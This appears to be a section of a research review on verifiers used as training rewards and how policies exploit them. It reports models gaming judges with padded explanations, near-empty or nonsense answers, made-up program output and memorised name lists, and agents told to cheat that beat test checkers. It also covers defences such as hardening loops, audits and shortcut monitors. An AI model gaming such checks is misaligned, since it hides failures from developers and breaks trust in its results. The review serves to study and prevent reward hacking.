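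The finished reward model was used as a training reward, unlike AgentV-RL. It compared every pair of videos in a group, and each video's reward was its share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A group of 16 needs 120 comparisons for each section, but each comparison takes only one pass through a fairly small model.

On long videos with combined camera movements, the trained world model followed the commands 56.4% of the time, up from 19.7% before training. The earlier method WorldCompass, which uses separate rewards for camera movement and image quality, reached 54.8%.

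*WorldReward* also checks for reward hacking. If the policy had learned to exploit the reward model, the reward model should favor the policy's videos by a wider margin than people do. The table compares the policy's videos with those from WorldCompass.

| Judge | Camera movement, wins and losses | Visual quality, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| WorldReward's model | 43.5% and 38.6% | 55.9% and 27.3% |
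| GPT-5.5 | 41.5% and 39.4% | 50.6% and 29.8% |
| People | 39.8% and 34.8% | 48.9% and 25.2% |

For camera movement, the reward model's margin is almost the same as people's, at about five points. For visual quality, its margin is 29 points and theirs is 24. The policy could have slightly exploited the reward model, or the gap could be noise from 200 pairs of videos. People also preferred the policy's videos, so most of the gain was real.

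The results for individual pairs are similar. The reward model agreed with people's judgements of camera movement 70.3% of the time in this study, down from 77.6% on the original benchmark. GPT-5.5's agreement also fell, from 74.2% to 69.1%, even though the policy had not trained against it, so the new pairs were probably just harder to judge. The study covers only the end of one training run, but neither AgentV-RL nor the Argos comparison includes a human check of this kind.

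### What each verifier can detect in unfamiliar outputs

As training changes the policy, these verifiers differ in how much new evidence they can collect.

| Verifier | Evidence it gathers during training | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Argos | Object locations in the question's image, and a comparison with the correct answer | Poor reasoning that comes with a right answer and a few easy points |
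| AgentV-RL, if used as a reward | New checks and calculations for each solution | A false step that it doesn't think to check |
| WorldReward | None beyond the two videos | A kind of defect missing from its training examples |

Argos has an advantage over a verifier for generated video because its detector examines an image from the dataset, which the policy can't change. However strange the policy's reasoning becomes, the detector is still detecting dogs in an ordinary photograph. The policy does control the labels and coordinates, so it can still choose objects that are easy to find. When the policy is a world model, it generates the pixels that the verifier examines, so the input to every tool changes as the policy changes.

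AgentV-RL could adapt its checks to a new style of solution, and a Python calculation gives the same result no matter which model wrote the solution. But the verifier has to choose the right calculation to run, and it learned to do that from one model's mistakes.

WorldReward's reward model is the least able to adapt. It retains the agent's past corrections but can't inspect more frames as the agent can. If the policy learned to fake a left turn by fading into a new scene that appears to lie to the left, an agent could open the frames in between and see the fade. The reward model receives only the start, middle and end of each movement, so it might accept the turn if none of its examples contained such a fade.

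All three verifiers would normally stay fixed while a policy trains. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes a tradeoff between a frozen verifier, whose bias is fixed, and one that changes with the policy, whose bias shifts. The survey found no report that compares verifiers that depend on the policy to different degrees.

### What tools add

A tool can supply evidence that the verifier's model doesn't have. A language model may accept a wrong multiplication result because the solution around it is well written, but Python will compute the right one. An object detector can find that there is no dog at the coordinates where the policy claims to see one.

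Tools can also fail, and a tool call that runs without an error may still check the wrong thing. In AgentV-RL, about 12% of Python calls failed or exceeded the limit, and the rate was nearly the same for right and wrong verdicts. The number of calls differed more, with a median of one for right verdicts and zero for wrong ones, so at least half of the wrong verdicts were reached without Python. Some of those problems may have had nothing to calculate, but in others the verifier may have failed to detect that a check was needed.

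A verifier can also reward a wrong answer by choosing the wrong scoring function. If a picture contains 21 birds and the policy answers 20, Argos's exact match rejects the answer, but its 5% tolerance accepts it. Even the recommended scoring function can be too lenient. Argos's instructions suggest the 5% tolerance for probabilities, but when the correct value is below 1, the formula allows an absolute error of 0.05, so an answer of 0 passes when the true probability is 0.04.

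A policy might also learn to influence which scoring function is chosen. Argos's selector receives the policy's answer before it picks a function, so an answer such as "approximately 20" could make a counting question look like an estimate. If that wording led the selector to choose a function that allows a numerical tolerance more often, GRPO would reinforce the wording along with the wrong count.

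## What happens when a model trains against a verifier for many steps

A verifier that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about half of the rollouts it rewards. Suppose it accepts 5% of failures and rejects 5% of successes. If a fraction $s$ of all rollouts succeed, the share of rewarded rollouts that actually failed is

$$\frac{0.05\,(1-s)}{0.05\,(1-s)+0.95\,s}.$$

If a verifier judges both successes and failures with 95% accuracy, 5% of the rewarded rollouts are failures when half of all rollouts succeed, and 50% are failures when only one in twenty succeeds. A policy that explores unfamiliar tasks may produce a far higher share of failures than a test set contains. In Li and colleagues' October test, only a third of the clips deserved no credit.

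If a verifier misjudges a random 5% of successes and 5% of failures, the errors would mostly slow training down, because the average update still favours success. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because the policy can learn to exploit the pattern, which raises the error rate during training. A test on fixed rollouts measures only the error rate at the start.

Most of the evidence comes from language models that trained against passive verifiers, either judges or checking programs.

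### How the error rate rises

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the verifier accepts some wrong answers. In its experiment, the verifier checks only the last part of the final answer, so it never rejects a correct answer but accepts some wrong ones. Both earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour correct answers over the accepted wrong ones.

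An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a policy can give three answers to a problem: the correct one, a wrong one that the verifier accepts and a wrong one that it rejects. Their probabilities are $p_C$, $p_A$ and $p_R$. Each answer has an adjustable score $\theta$, and a higher score makes the answer more likely. If the probabilities depend on the scores in the usual way (a softmax), a small training step changes the scores of the two rewarded answers by amounts proportional to

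$$\Delta\theta_C \propto p_C\,p_R, \qquad \Delta\theta_A \propto p_A\,p_R.$$

The more common of the two therefore gains faster. If the correct answer starts at 5% and the accepted error at 10%, training proceeds like this:

| Average reward | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| 51% | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| 71% | 13% | 58% | 29% |
| 96% | 8% | 88% | 4% |

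The policy improves at first, but then correct answers become rarer while the reward keeps rising. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, goes from 11% to 96%, even though the verifier doesn't change. If the starting shares were swapped, the correct answer would end up ahead by the same margin. This is only a sketch, because a real model shares its parameters across many problems.

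Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, measured the rise in an experiment on adding decimal numbers, where a program can compute the right answer. Two language models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with an error-free verifier. Flipping some of the rewards at random delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the verifier instead accepted answers that were merely close, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every rollout then earned the full reward, so GRPO had few differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy levelled off lower than with the error-free verifier.

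The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed the policies. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first, but the policies ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was one that typically opens a polite reply, the models kept doing the arithmetic and accuracy levelled off. When it was the name of a programming language, they learned to write a program and make up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The models had learned the whole style that goes with the word, so the damage depended on how that style affected the arithmetic.

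### Accurate judges that fail in training

Developers planted the flaws in those experiments, but policies also find unintentional ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B language model on mathematics problems with a two-part verifier. A program compared each answer with the known solution. A small language model then rechecked the answers that the program rejected, because such programs often reject correct answers in an unusual format.

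Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model to make it a better judge. On answers that the program had rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 68% to 73%. Its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts) rose from 49% to 62%.

GPT-4o, whose grades had closely matched those of two human annotators, also graded the policy's answers to 1,000 questions at each checkpoint. For about 450 iterations, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. Then the reward surged, GPT-4o's grades eventually fell steeply, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to produce near-empty answers and long stretches of meaningless text, which the fine-tuned judge accepted.

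Without fine-tuning, the same small model judged less accurately, but its rewards stayed aligned with GPT-4o's grades and it produced a better policy. At their best checkpoints, the policies averaged 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks with the judge without fine-tuning, 55.6% with the fine-tuned judge and 55.0% with the program alone.

However, the original judge also accepted near-empty answers on about 24% of test problems, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit this weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* proposes a risk measure called exposure, which is how often the policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

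*Which Loopholes Get Found?* fine-tuned a 1.5B policy to produce known tricks at chosen rates, then trained it against seven judges. In all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the judge, the trick with the highest exposure took hold first. The trick that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only 6 of the 12.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to which tricks the model would exploit. Each predictor's score is the chance that it ranks an exploited trick above an unexploited one, so guessing scores 50%. Exposure scored 97.4%, the judge's acceptance rate for each trick scored 93.7%, and its ordinary accuracy scored 37.9%. The accuracy comparison is a little unfair, because a single figure per judge can't distinguish between tricks. Still, the experiment included both judges from Huang and colleagues' comparison, with the same starting policies. On hard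 problems, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and vulnerable in all three runs, while the original was 93.3% accurate and vulnerable in one of three.

The results also support the base-rate argument. On hard problems, which the original policy solved 17% of the time, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs with planted tricks. On easy problems, which the original policy solved 76% of the time, it never exploited the judge. An accepted trick on a hard problem is often one of the few rewarded answers in its group, so GRPO gave it about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy problem. The hard and easy problems came from different sources, which could explain part of the gap.

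Wider exploration therefore carries a further risk if it takes the policy into harder tasks, where each undeserved reward has a larger effect.

Policies did not learn to exploit every judge. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout. A judge's resistance to nonsense seems to be partly separate from its accuracy on ordinary answers. xVerify-3B was more accurate than the judge that failed, but a 0.5B version of xVerify, with the same 62% recall as that judge and somewhat better precision, accepted the known tricks on at most 0.4% of problems. In the later study, no policy exploited the 0.5B version in any of six runs.

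### Weak and strong judges over a long run

Many tasks have no known answer to compare with, so developers often give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a 7B language model on medical and science questions. They compared two judges with a panel of three frontier models. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

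With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score for the same answers rose much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

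Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues also identified the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met for each policy and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These percentages are much higher than the judges' error rates on the original policy's answers, where the strong judge wrongly credited only about 5% of the criteria. One reason is that the percentages cover only verdicts that have changed. As real progress slows, errors make up more of those changes even if the judge gets no worse. The growing gap between the weak judge's reward and the panel's score is therefore better evidence of hacking than the rise from 39% to 65%.

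Larger policies showed the same pattern. When 14B and 32B models were trained against the weak judge, the rejected share on medical questions again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The weak judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things an answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one.

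Even correct marking wouldn't have solved the whole problem. On medical questions, the panel preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model for 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model for 78% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for avoiding faults. An agent that works from a fixed list, such as the October agent of Li and colleagues, has the same weakness if the list leaves out something important.

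The panel might share blind spots with the training judges, and each combination of judge and subject had only one training run. But doctors wrote the HealthBench criteria, so the decline there doesn't depend on the training rubrics.

### Undue credit and withheld credit

Judges can score a rollout too high or too low, and the direction of the error affects what the policy learns. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a setting where a program can compute the true score of every rollout. Access rules allow or block a software agent's requests, and a 4B language model has to explain each decision by naming which of ten features of the request determined it.

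There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can try them all and work out exactly which features matter. An explanation gets a high true score if it names those features and few others.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained the model for 150 steps against verifiers with different faults while recording the true score. The table shows the results for the main types of verifier, with two numbers where there were two runs. Before training, the true score on held-out cases was 0.73.

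| Training verifier | Its own score at the end of training | True score on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Ignores irrelevant features in the explanation | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Lacks one access rule | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 1.00 | 0.87 |

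The verifier's score was almost useless as a guide to the true score. Three of the verifiers in the table gave a final score of 1.00 in at least one run, and the true scores in those runs ranged from 0.67 to 0.87. The policy trained with a missing access rule did about as well as one trained on the exact score, although its verifier scored it only 0.62 or 0.46.

Arunkumar and colleagues distinguish four patterns:

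- **Padding:** The verifier asks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision. The policy learned to name up to eight or nine features, even where three were enough, because extra features cost nothing.
- **Starvation:** The verifier checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. Almost every rollout passed immediately, so 137 of the 150 steps had no differences in reward to learn from.
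- **Dilution:** The verifier misreads features at random. This weakened the training signal without giving the policy a trick to learn. At an error rate of 5%, the true score still reached 0.82.
- **Harmless errors:** The verifier gets the scores wrong but mostly ranks the explanations correctly, so the policy still learned.

The random errors occurred at a rate of 15% per feature, so with ten features to read, the chance of at least one mistake in a rollout was $1-0.85^{10}$, or 80%.

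Arunkumar and colleagues compared verifiers that gave undue credit with verifiers that withheld deserved credit. They divided the loss in true score by how often the verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, after allowing for steps with no signal. By this measure, giving undue credit was 2.3 times as harmful.

Training makes a verifier's undue rewards more common and its wrongful rejections less common, because the policy learns to produce whatever the verifier rewards. If the verifier gives undue credit for padding, the policy pads more with each update. The policy also learns to avoid any type of good answer that the verifier wrongly rejects, so that error comes up less often.

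Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, which at first was nearly all of them. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. They could do this only because there was another way to earn the reward. If the verifier rejects every answer in some domain, the policy can't learn anything there.

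Withheld credit is still a significant problem, despite the factor of 2.3. The verifier that misread features 15% of the time tended to score explanations too low, and the policy trained against it had an average true score of 0.66, almost as low as the 0.65 after padding. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a study of random errors on school mathematics in which false negatives did more damage than false positives. A policy can't learn to exploit false positives that occur at random, whereas false negatives withhold reward for successes that may already be rare.

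Undue credit is also harder to notice. The misreading verifier gave poor scores, which would prompt developers to investigate, but the padded explanations looked almost perfect. On a collection of real access policies, the model that padded its explanations even got the highest overall score of any version, because naming nearly every feature happened to raise the score there. The problem was visible only in the separate precision figure.

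A second implementation did not replicate the size of the damage. The verifier that ignored irrelevant features still reduced the true score in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. The ratio between the two directions was 3.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. The experiments support the direction of the difference much better than its size.

### Evidence that the policy does not write

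In all these cases, the policy wrote the text that the judge read. A verifier can be harder to fool if it tests the answer against something the policy couldn't prepare for.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east. A good answer might be that trains with a red car go east. A model could instead list every eastbound train by name. This list labels all the examples correctly, so it passes a verifier that checks only the labels, but it contains no general rule.

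The remedy was to rename the trains and cars after the model had answered, then apply its rule to the renamed examples. An answer that only lists names fails this test, but a rule about red cars still works.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7B model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker as the reward and one with the renaming check. In the first run, they also scored the answers with the renaming check but didn't use that score as a reward. The two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original checker's score kept rising while the renaming check's score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero.

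This is good evidence that a small change to a verifier can remove the incentive for a particular trick. The renaming check is a fixed program, so the improvement didn't require a smarter judge. But the gap measures only reliance on names. A policy could still learn an overcomplicated rule that fits the examples, and both checks would accept it.

The shortcut also appeared in released models. Out of 1,000 tasks, Olmo 3 32B never used it, whereas Olmo 3.1 32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, used it 13 times. GPT-5 mini never used it at low reasoning effort but used it more than 80 times at high effort. These comparisons fit the training experiment, although the released models may differ in other ways too.

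*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks on a simulated phone, has a verifier that uses more evidence than a judge that reads only an answer. The verifier compares every action that changes something on the phone with a reference solution prepared by people. Details such as an email's recipient must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text has the right meaning. On 450 runs with human labels, the verifier was right 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model that judged the whole run by itself.

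When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the policy still learned to exploit it. On information-seeking tasks, the only action to check was the agent's final message. The policy learned to fill this message with increasingly complex text that resembled code and contained no useful answer, and the language model inside the verifier accepted it. Froger and colleagues added a general check on the message's style, which stopped this and prevented further reward hacking in their follow-up experiments.

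The failure happened on search tasks, where the verifier depended most on the policy's own words and the message alone could earn an undeserved reward. Persuasive text has little effect on a task such as updating contacts, because the policy has to make the right changes to the right entries and an exact comparison checks those changes.

Froger and colleagues don't report how the error rate changed during training, or how long they continued training after adding the style check. The 98% figure comes from ordinary runs by various models. The published precision and recall imply only about one or two false positives among roughly 300 failed runs. A sample of that size would probably miss a trick that appears once in a thousand failures.

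### What this means for agentic verifiers

We can't assume these results hold for verifiers that gather evidence. Such verifiers have more ways to catch an error, but they also make more decisions that a policy might influence. The closest test so far is VeriCUA's training run on computer tasks, but its verifier rarely inspected the live system.

The length of a run also matters, because a verifier can look reliable for hundreds of steps and then fail. The rewards had visibly diverged from the truth by about step 50 in the arithmetic experiment, step 250 in the train experiment and iteration 450 in the mathematics experiment. The amount of training in a step differs between these studies, so the numbers don't predict when another run will fail. Argos's comparison, at 15 training steps, was much too short to rule out a later failure.

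There is even less evidence on robot verifiers. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of verifying robot behaviour. It found that researchers had measured how well verifiers agree with people, and sometimes how well the trained robot performs, but not how far a robot policy can optimise against a learned verifier before the verifier's scores stop tracking the task. The survey also describes one verifier whose accuracy differed by eight points between generated videos and recordings of the same tasks, which the verifier's developers attribute to artefacts in the generated videos. Training a world model could make such artefacts more common if the verifier scores them highly.

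Li and colleagues' October agent withholds credit when the evidence is unclear. Wrongly withholding credit does less damage than wrongly giving it, but all of the agent's evidence still comes from the policy's own frames.

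## Finding and repairing a verifier's errors before and during training

Developers can look for a verifier's errors before a policy learns to exploit them, most simply by giving the verifier outputs whose quality they already know. Arunkumar and colleagues generated explanations of known quality for 60 cases and counted how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The verifier that checked only the decision did no better than chance, and the one that ignored irrelevant features preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time. In a similar test, a language model acting as judge did so 9% of the time, which is consistent with how little harm it did in training. This kind of test doesn't require a training run, but it can only expose errors that the chosen outputs trigger.

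### Attacking and repairing a verifier before training

Models can also search for a verifier's errors. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow for doing this on tasks in which an agent works on a computer and a program, the verifier, checks the result. In an audit of 1,860 such tasks from five benchmarks, agents told to cheat earned undeserved credit on 22% of the tasks without seeing the verifier's code.

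The workflow starts from a task's instruction, its verifier, a reference solution and a collection of honest solutions by weaker models. It then goes through these steps:

1. **Separation:** The workflow runs the reference solution in a disposable workspace and lists the files that it changes. From then on, the verifier runs in a fresh workspace that receives only the listed files, so the agent can't edit the verifier directly.
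2. **Attack:** One model, the hacker, reads the verifier's code and gets three attempts to earn full credit without doing the task. A judge model decides whether a rewarded attempt really cheated.
3. **Repair:** Another model, the fixer, studies the successful attack and changes the verifier, the list of files or the agent's workspace.
4. **Validation:** A reviewer model rejects repairs that weaken the checks or change the task. The stored honest solutions must still pass, and a fresh model must solve the task from the instruction alone.
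5. **Repetition:** The hacker attacks the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds. The loop usually stops early if all three attempts fail.

The fresh solution in step 4 catches repairs that are too strict. In one task, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but a fresh honest solution failed because it needed a file that the fixer had removed from the list. The fixer put the file back and kept its new checks.

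Zeng and colleagues tested whether today's models can protect verifiers against stronger models. The hacker and fixer used GPT-5.6-Luna on Terminal Bench and SETA, two collections of command-line tasks, and GPT-5.6-Terra on KernelBench, where the task is to write faster programs for graphics processors. Three stronger models then attacked the original and repaired verifiers, with three attempts per task. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after the whole workflow.

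| Tasks | Stronger model | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 to 7.8 | 82.4 to 49.3 | 90.5 to 92.5 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 to 12.1 | 99.3 to 63.1 | 93.1 to 91.2 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 to 8.2 | 83.3 to 40.2 | 80.7 to 79.1 |
| SETA (155) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 69.0 to 20.2 | 80.6 to 66.2 | 94.2 to 90.3 |
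| | Claude Opus 5 | 90.1 to 35.1 | 98.9 to 74.2 | 95.3 to 90.3 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 to 27.5 | 92.9 to 71.8 | 92.5 to 84.5 |
| KernelBench (53) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 to 0.0 | 95.6 to 62.9 | 95.6 to 96.9 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 to 0.0 | 98.1 to 81.1 | 98.7 to 98.1 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9 to 1.9 | 64.2 to 44.0 | 92.5 to 90.6 |

The workflow gave good protection against attackers who couldn't read the verifier, though less on SETA than elsewhere. Attackers who could read it still succeeded in 40% to 81% of attempts. Opus 5 with the code found at least one working attack on 72% of the Terminal Bench tasks, 87% of the SETA tasks and 89% of the KernelBench tasks. (GPT-5.6-Sol decided which successes counted as cheating, including its own.)

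These attackers were told to cheat, which a policy in training normally isn't, but they had only three attempts per task, whereas a policy may get thousands. Opus 5 originally cheated on 295 of the tasks without seeing the code, and after the repairs it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. An attack with a 20% chance of success would fail all three attempts 51% of the time, so some of those 201 verifiers probably still have errors that a policy could find in a long training run.

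On Terminal Bench, separation by itself stopped most attacks based on published descriptions of exploits, cutting Opus 5's success rate from 95% to 18%. It hardly affected attacks by Opus 5 with the verifier's code, which still succeeded 96% of the time. Two rounds of attack and repair brought that rate down to 77%, and 13 more brought it to 63%. When the weaker hacker couldn't read the verifier, the rate ended at 91%, so access to the code partly made up for the hacker's lack of ability.

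Skipping validation reduced successful attacks further, to 58%, but honest success fell to 71%.

Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 attacks and making a single repair. With validation, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83% of its attempts with the code. The full loop did much better but cost about six times as much, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. The full loop is still cheap, at $1.45 to $4.42 per task.

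They haven't trained a policy on the repaired verifiers. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a real reinforcement learning run in which the developers separated the agent from the verifier by keeping the correct solutions and hidden tests out of the agent's workspace and restoring the official test files after the agent had stopped. They report no comparison without these measures, so the effect on cheating is unknown.

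### What the training record cannot reveal

Some errors will survive any search before training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses what happens to them when the verifier stays fixed. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct rollout, the share of correct rollouts is $p(1-q)$. The reward rises while correctness falls whenever

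$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The left side is the correctness lost because accepted rollouts are getting worse, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more rollouts. Suppose the verifier accepts half of all rollouts and 30% of those are wrong, so 35% of all rollouts are correct. If acceptance rises to 60% and the wrong share to 40%, correctness still rises slightly, to 36%. If the wrong share rises to 50% instead, correctness falls to 30%, even though the reward rises by the same amount.

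The paper also derives when $q$ grows. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected rollouts more likely. Then $q$ grows if

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term is positive if learning to produce correct rollouts instead of rejected ones raises the probability of accepted errors even more, and negative if it moves the policy away from those errors. The second term is never negative and grows as errors become more common, so errors can speed up their own growth. In a small simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when half were wrong.

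Training records can't show which of these is happening unless they include some other information about correctness. Suppose two tasks have the same prompts and the same verifier, but the verifier accepts only correct rollouts in the first task and accepts some wrong ones in the second. If training starts from the same policy and uses the same random numbers, the rollouts, rewards and updates will be identical. A monitor that sees only these records will therefore give the same answer for both tasks and be wrong about one. For the same reason, a KL penalty can't guarantee fewer errors without also losing correct rollouts.

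The result doesn't rule out monitors that use additional information about the task. GARDO's uncertainty flag, for example, draws on other reward models. An agentic verifier also adds information when it opens a file or tracks a cup, but once its verdict is the reward, the result applies to its remaining errors.

### Correcting the policy with audits

An audit supplies the missing information by finding out whether an accepted rollout is really correct. The paper's method, projected audit correction, uses audits as follows:

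1. The training program picks some accepted rollouts and gets their true labels.
2. It calculates how to change the policy's parameters to make the wrong ones less likely.
3. It removes the part of this change that would alter how often the verifier accepts rollouts overall.
4. It adds the rest to the ordinary training update.

If $g$ is the ordinary update direction and $h$ is the direction that makes the audited errors more likely, the correction is

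$$-\lambda\left(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. At each moment, the correction leaves total acceptance unchanged, so any probability that it takes away from accepted errors goes to correct rollouts. Simply penalising the audited errors could also suppress correct rollouts that resemble them.

The experiment used a 0.5B language model that had to replace digits according to a rule, while the verifier checked only the last two digits. Before reinforcement learning, the developers trained the model on examples, 30% of which were errors that the verifier accepts. After 20 rounds of GRPO without the correction, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter were.

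This was an easy case for auditing, because a program could supply perfect labels and the error was already common. The paper's guarantee also assumes that audits cover every accepted error, that the verifier never changes, and that the correction is strong enough throughout.

Robot videos would be harder to check. Li and colleagues generate 256 videos per update. Suppose the verifier gives credit to half of them, and people have time to check 32 of those, chosen at random. The table shows the chance that they find at least one video in which the robot failed.

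| Share of credited videos that failed | Chance of finding one in 1 update | In 5 updates | Updates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | Over 99% | 1 |
| 2% | 48% | 96% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 15% | 94 |

This budget would quickly reveal a common error, but the policy could learn to exploit a rare one long before anyone saw it. The last row requires about 3,000 checks, or 50 hours at a minute each. Finding one example is also much easier than correcting the policy, since an update based on a single failed video may move the policy in a poor direction.

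*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) recommends checking whether the wrong answers a verifier accepts are ones that the model already gives across many prompts. In its experiments, hacking increased as more prompts shared the same wrong answer. Auditing such answers first should find the dangerous errors sooner than random auditing would, but some random checks are still necessary to estimate the overall error rate.

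### Improving the verifier along with the policy

Audit correction changes the policy's update but not the verifier. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team argues that the verifier must change too, because "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". The team studied four ways of rewarding agents that write software.

The best evidence for changing a verifier during training comes from a project on bug fixing, where the reward comes from running tests. An agent first removed tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match their tests, which improved results on two of three benchmarks. A monitor then read the record of the coding agent's actions and penalised suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up an existing solution. After each stretch of training, another agent reviewed new rollouts, and recurring shortcuts were added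 to the monitor's list.

Averaged over three benchmarks, the policy trained without the monitor passed the tests in 69% of attempts, but the monitor flagged 29 percentage points of those passes as shortcuts. The policy trained with the monitor passed in 61% of attempts, with less than one percentage point flagged. Passes without a known shortcut therefore rose from 40% to 61%, although the policy that cheated would have looked better on test results alone. These figures come from the same monitor used in training, so they count a pass as legitimate if it used a shortcut the monitor doesn't recognise. The team also reports no run with a fixed list, so it is unclear whether updating the list helped.

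For web pages, the Qwen team used a judge that tries out the finished page. One model plans a series of clicks and other actions, a browser carries them out, and a second model scores the recording and the code. Using this judge as the reward produced better pages than using judges that saw only the code and still images. The policy exploited those judges by writing longer and longer code. The new judge tests pages in a live environment but can't change its plan after seeing what happens. The judge also stayed fixed during training, so the result supports giving a verifier better evidence but doesn't show whether updating the verifier during training helps.

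The third source of reward was feedback from software engineers at the company. A language model labelled their replies in 125,528 work sessions as positive, negative or neutral. Training on the labels gave a success rate of 59.8% on one bug-fixing benchmark, compared with 54.2% for ordinary imitation of the same sessions. The feedback all came from old records, so this experiment doesn't test whether a verifier can stay accurate as the policy changes.

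The fourth was an agent that evaluates whole software projects by writing and running its own tests. The team revised the agent's instructions five times after studying its mistakes, which included judging code without running it and repairing code before grading it. With the fourth version, the agent picked the best of up to four projects 67% of the time, up from 58% with the first. The fifth version added more detailed rules, and the rate fell to 60%. Adding rules can overload the model, even if each rule is sensible.

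The team used the fourth version to select examples for imitation. A model trained on the selected projects scored 23.5 on a benchmark. A model trained on a random selection of the same size scored 21.6, and one trained on all the projects, about twice as many, scored 24.8. The agent has not served as a reward in reinforcement learning, and the team leaves training it together with the policy for future work.

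### Whether exact checks also have to change

If a check agrees with the true goal on every possible rollout, no policy can raise the reward while doing worse at the task. For example, a program that checks sums by adding the numbers correctly will still be right when a much more capable model gives the answer. The Qwen team cites Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. But a verifier usually has a much narrower job. If a function has a limited number of inputs, the verifier can try them all, as Arunkumar and colleagues did with access requests.

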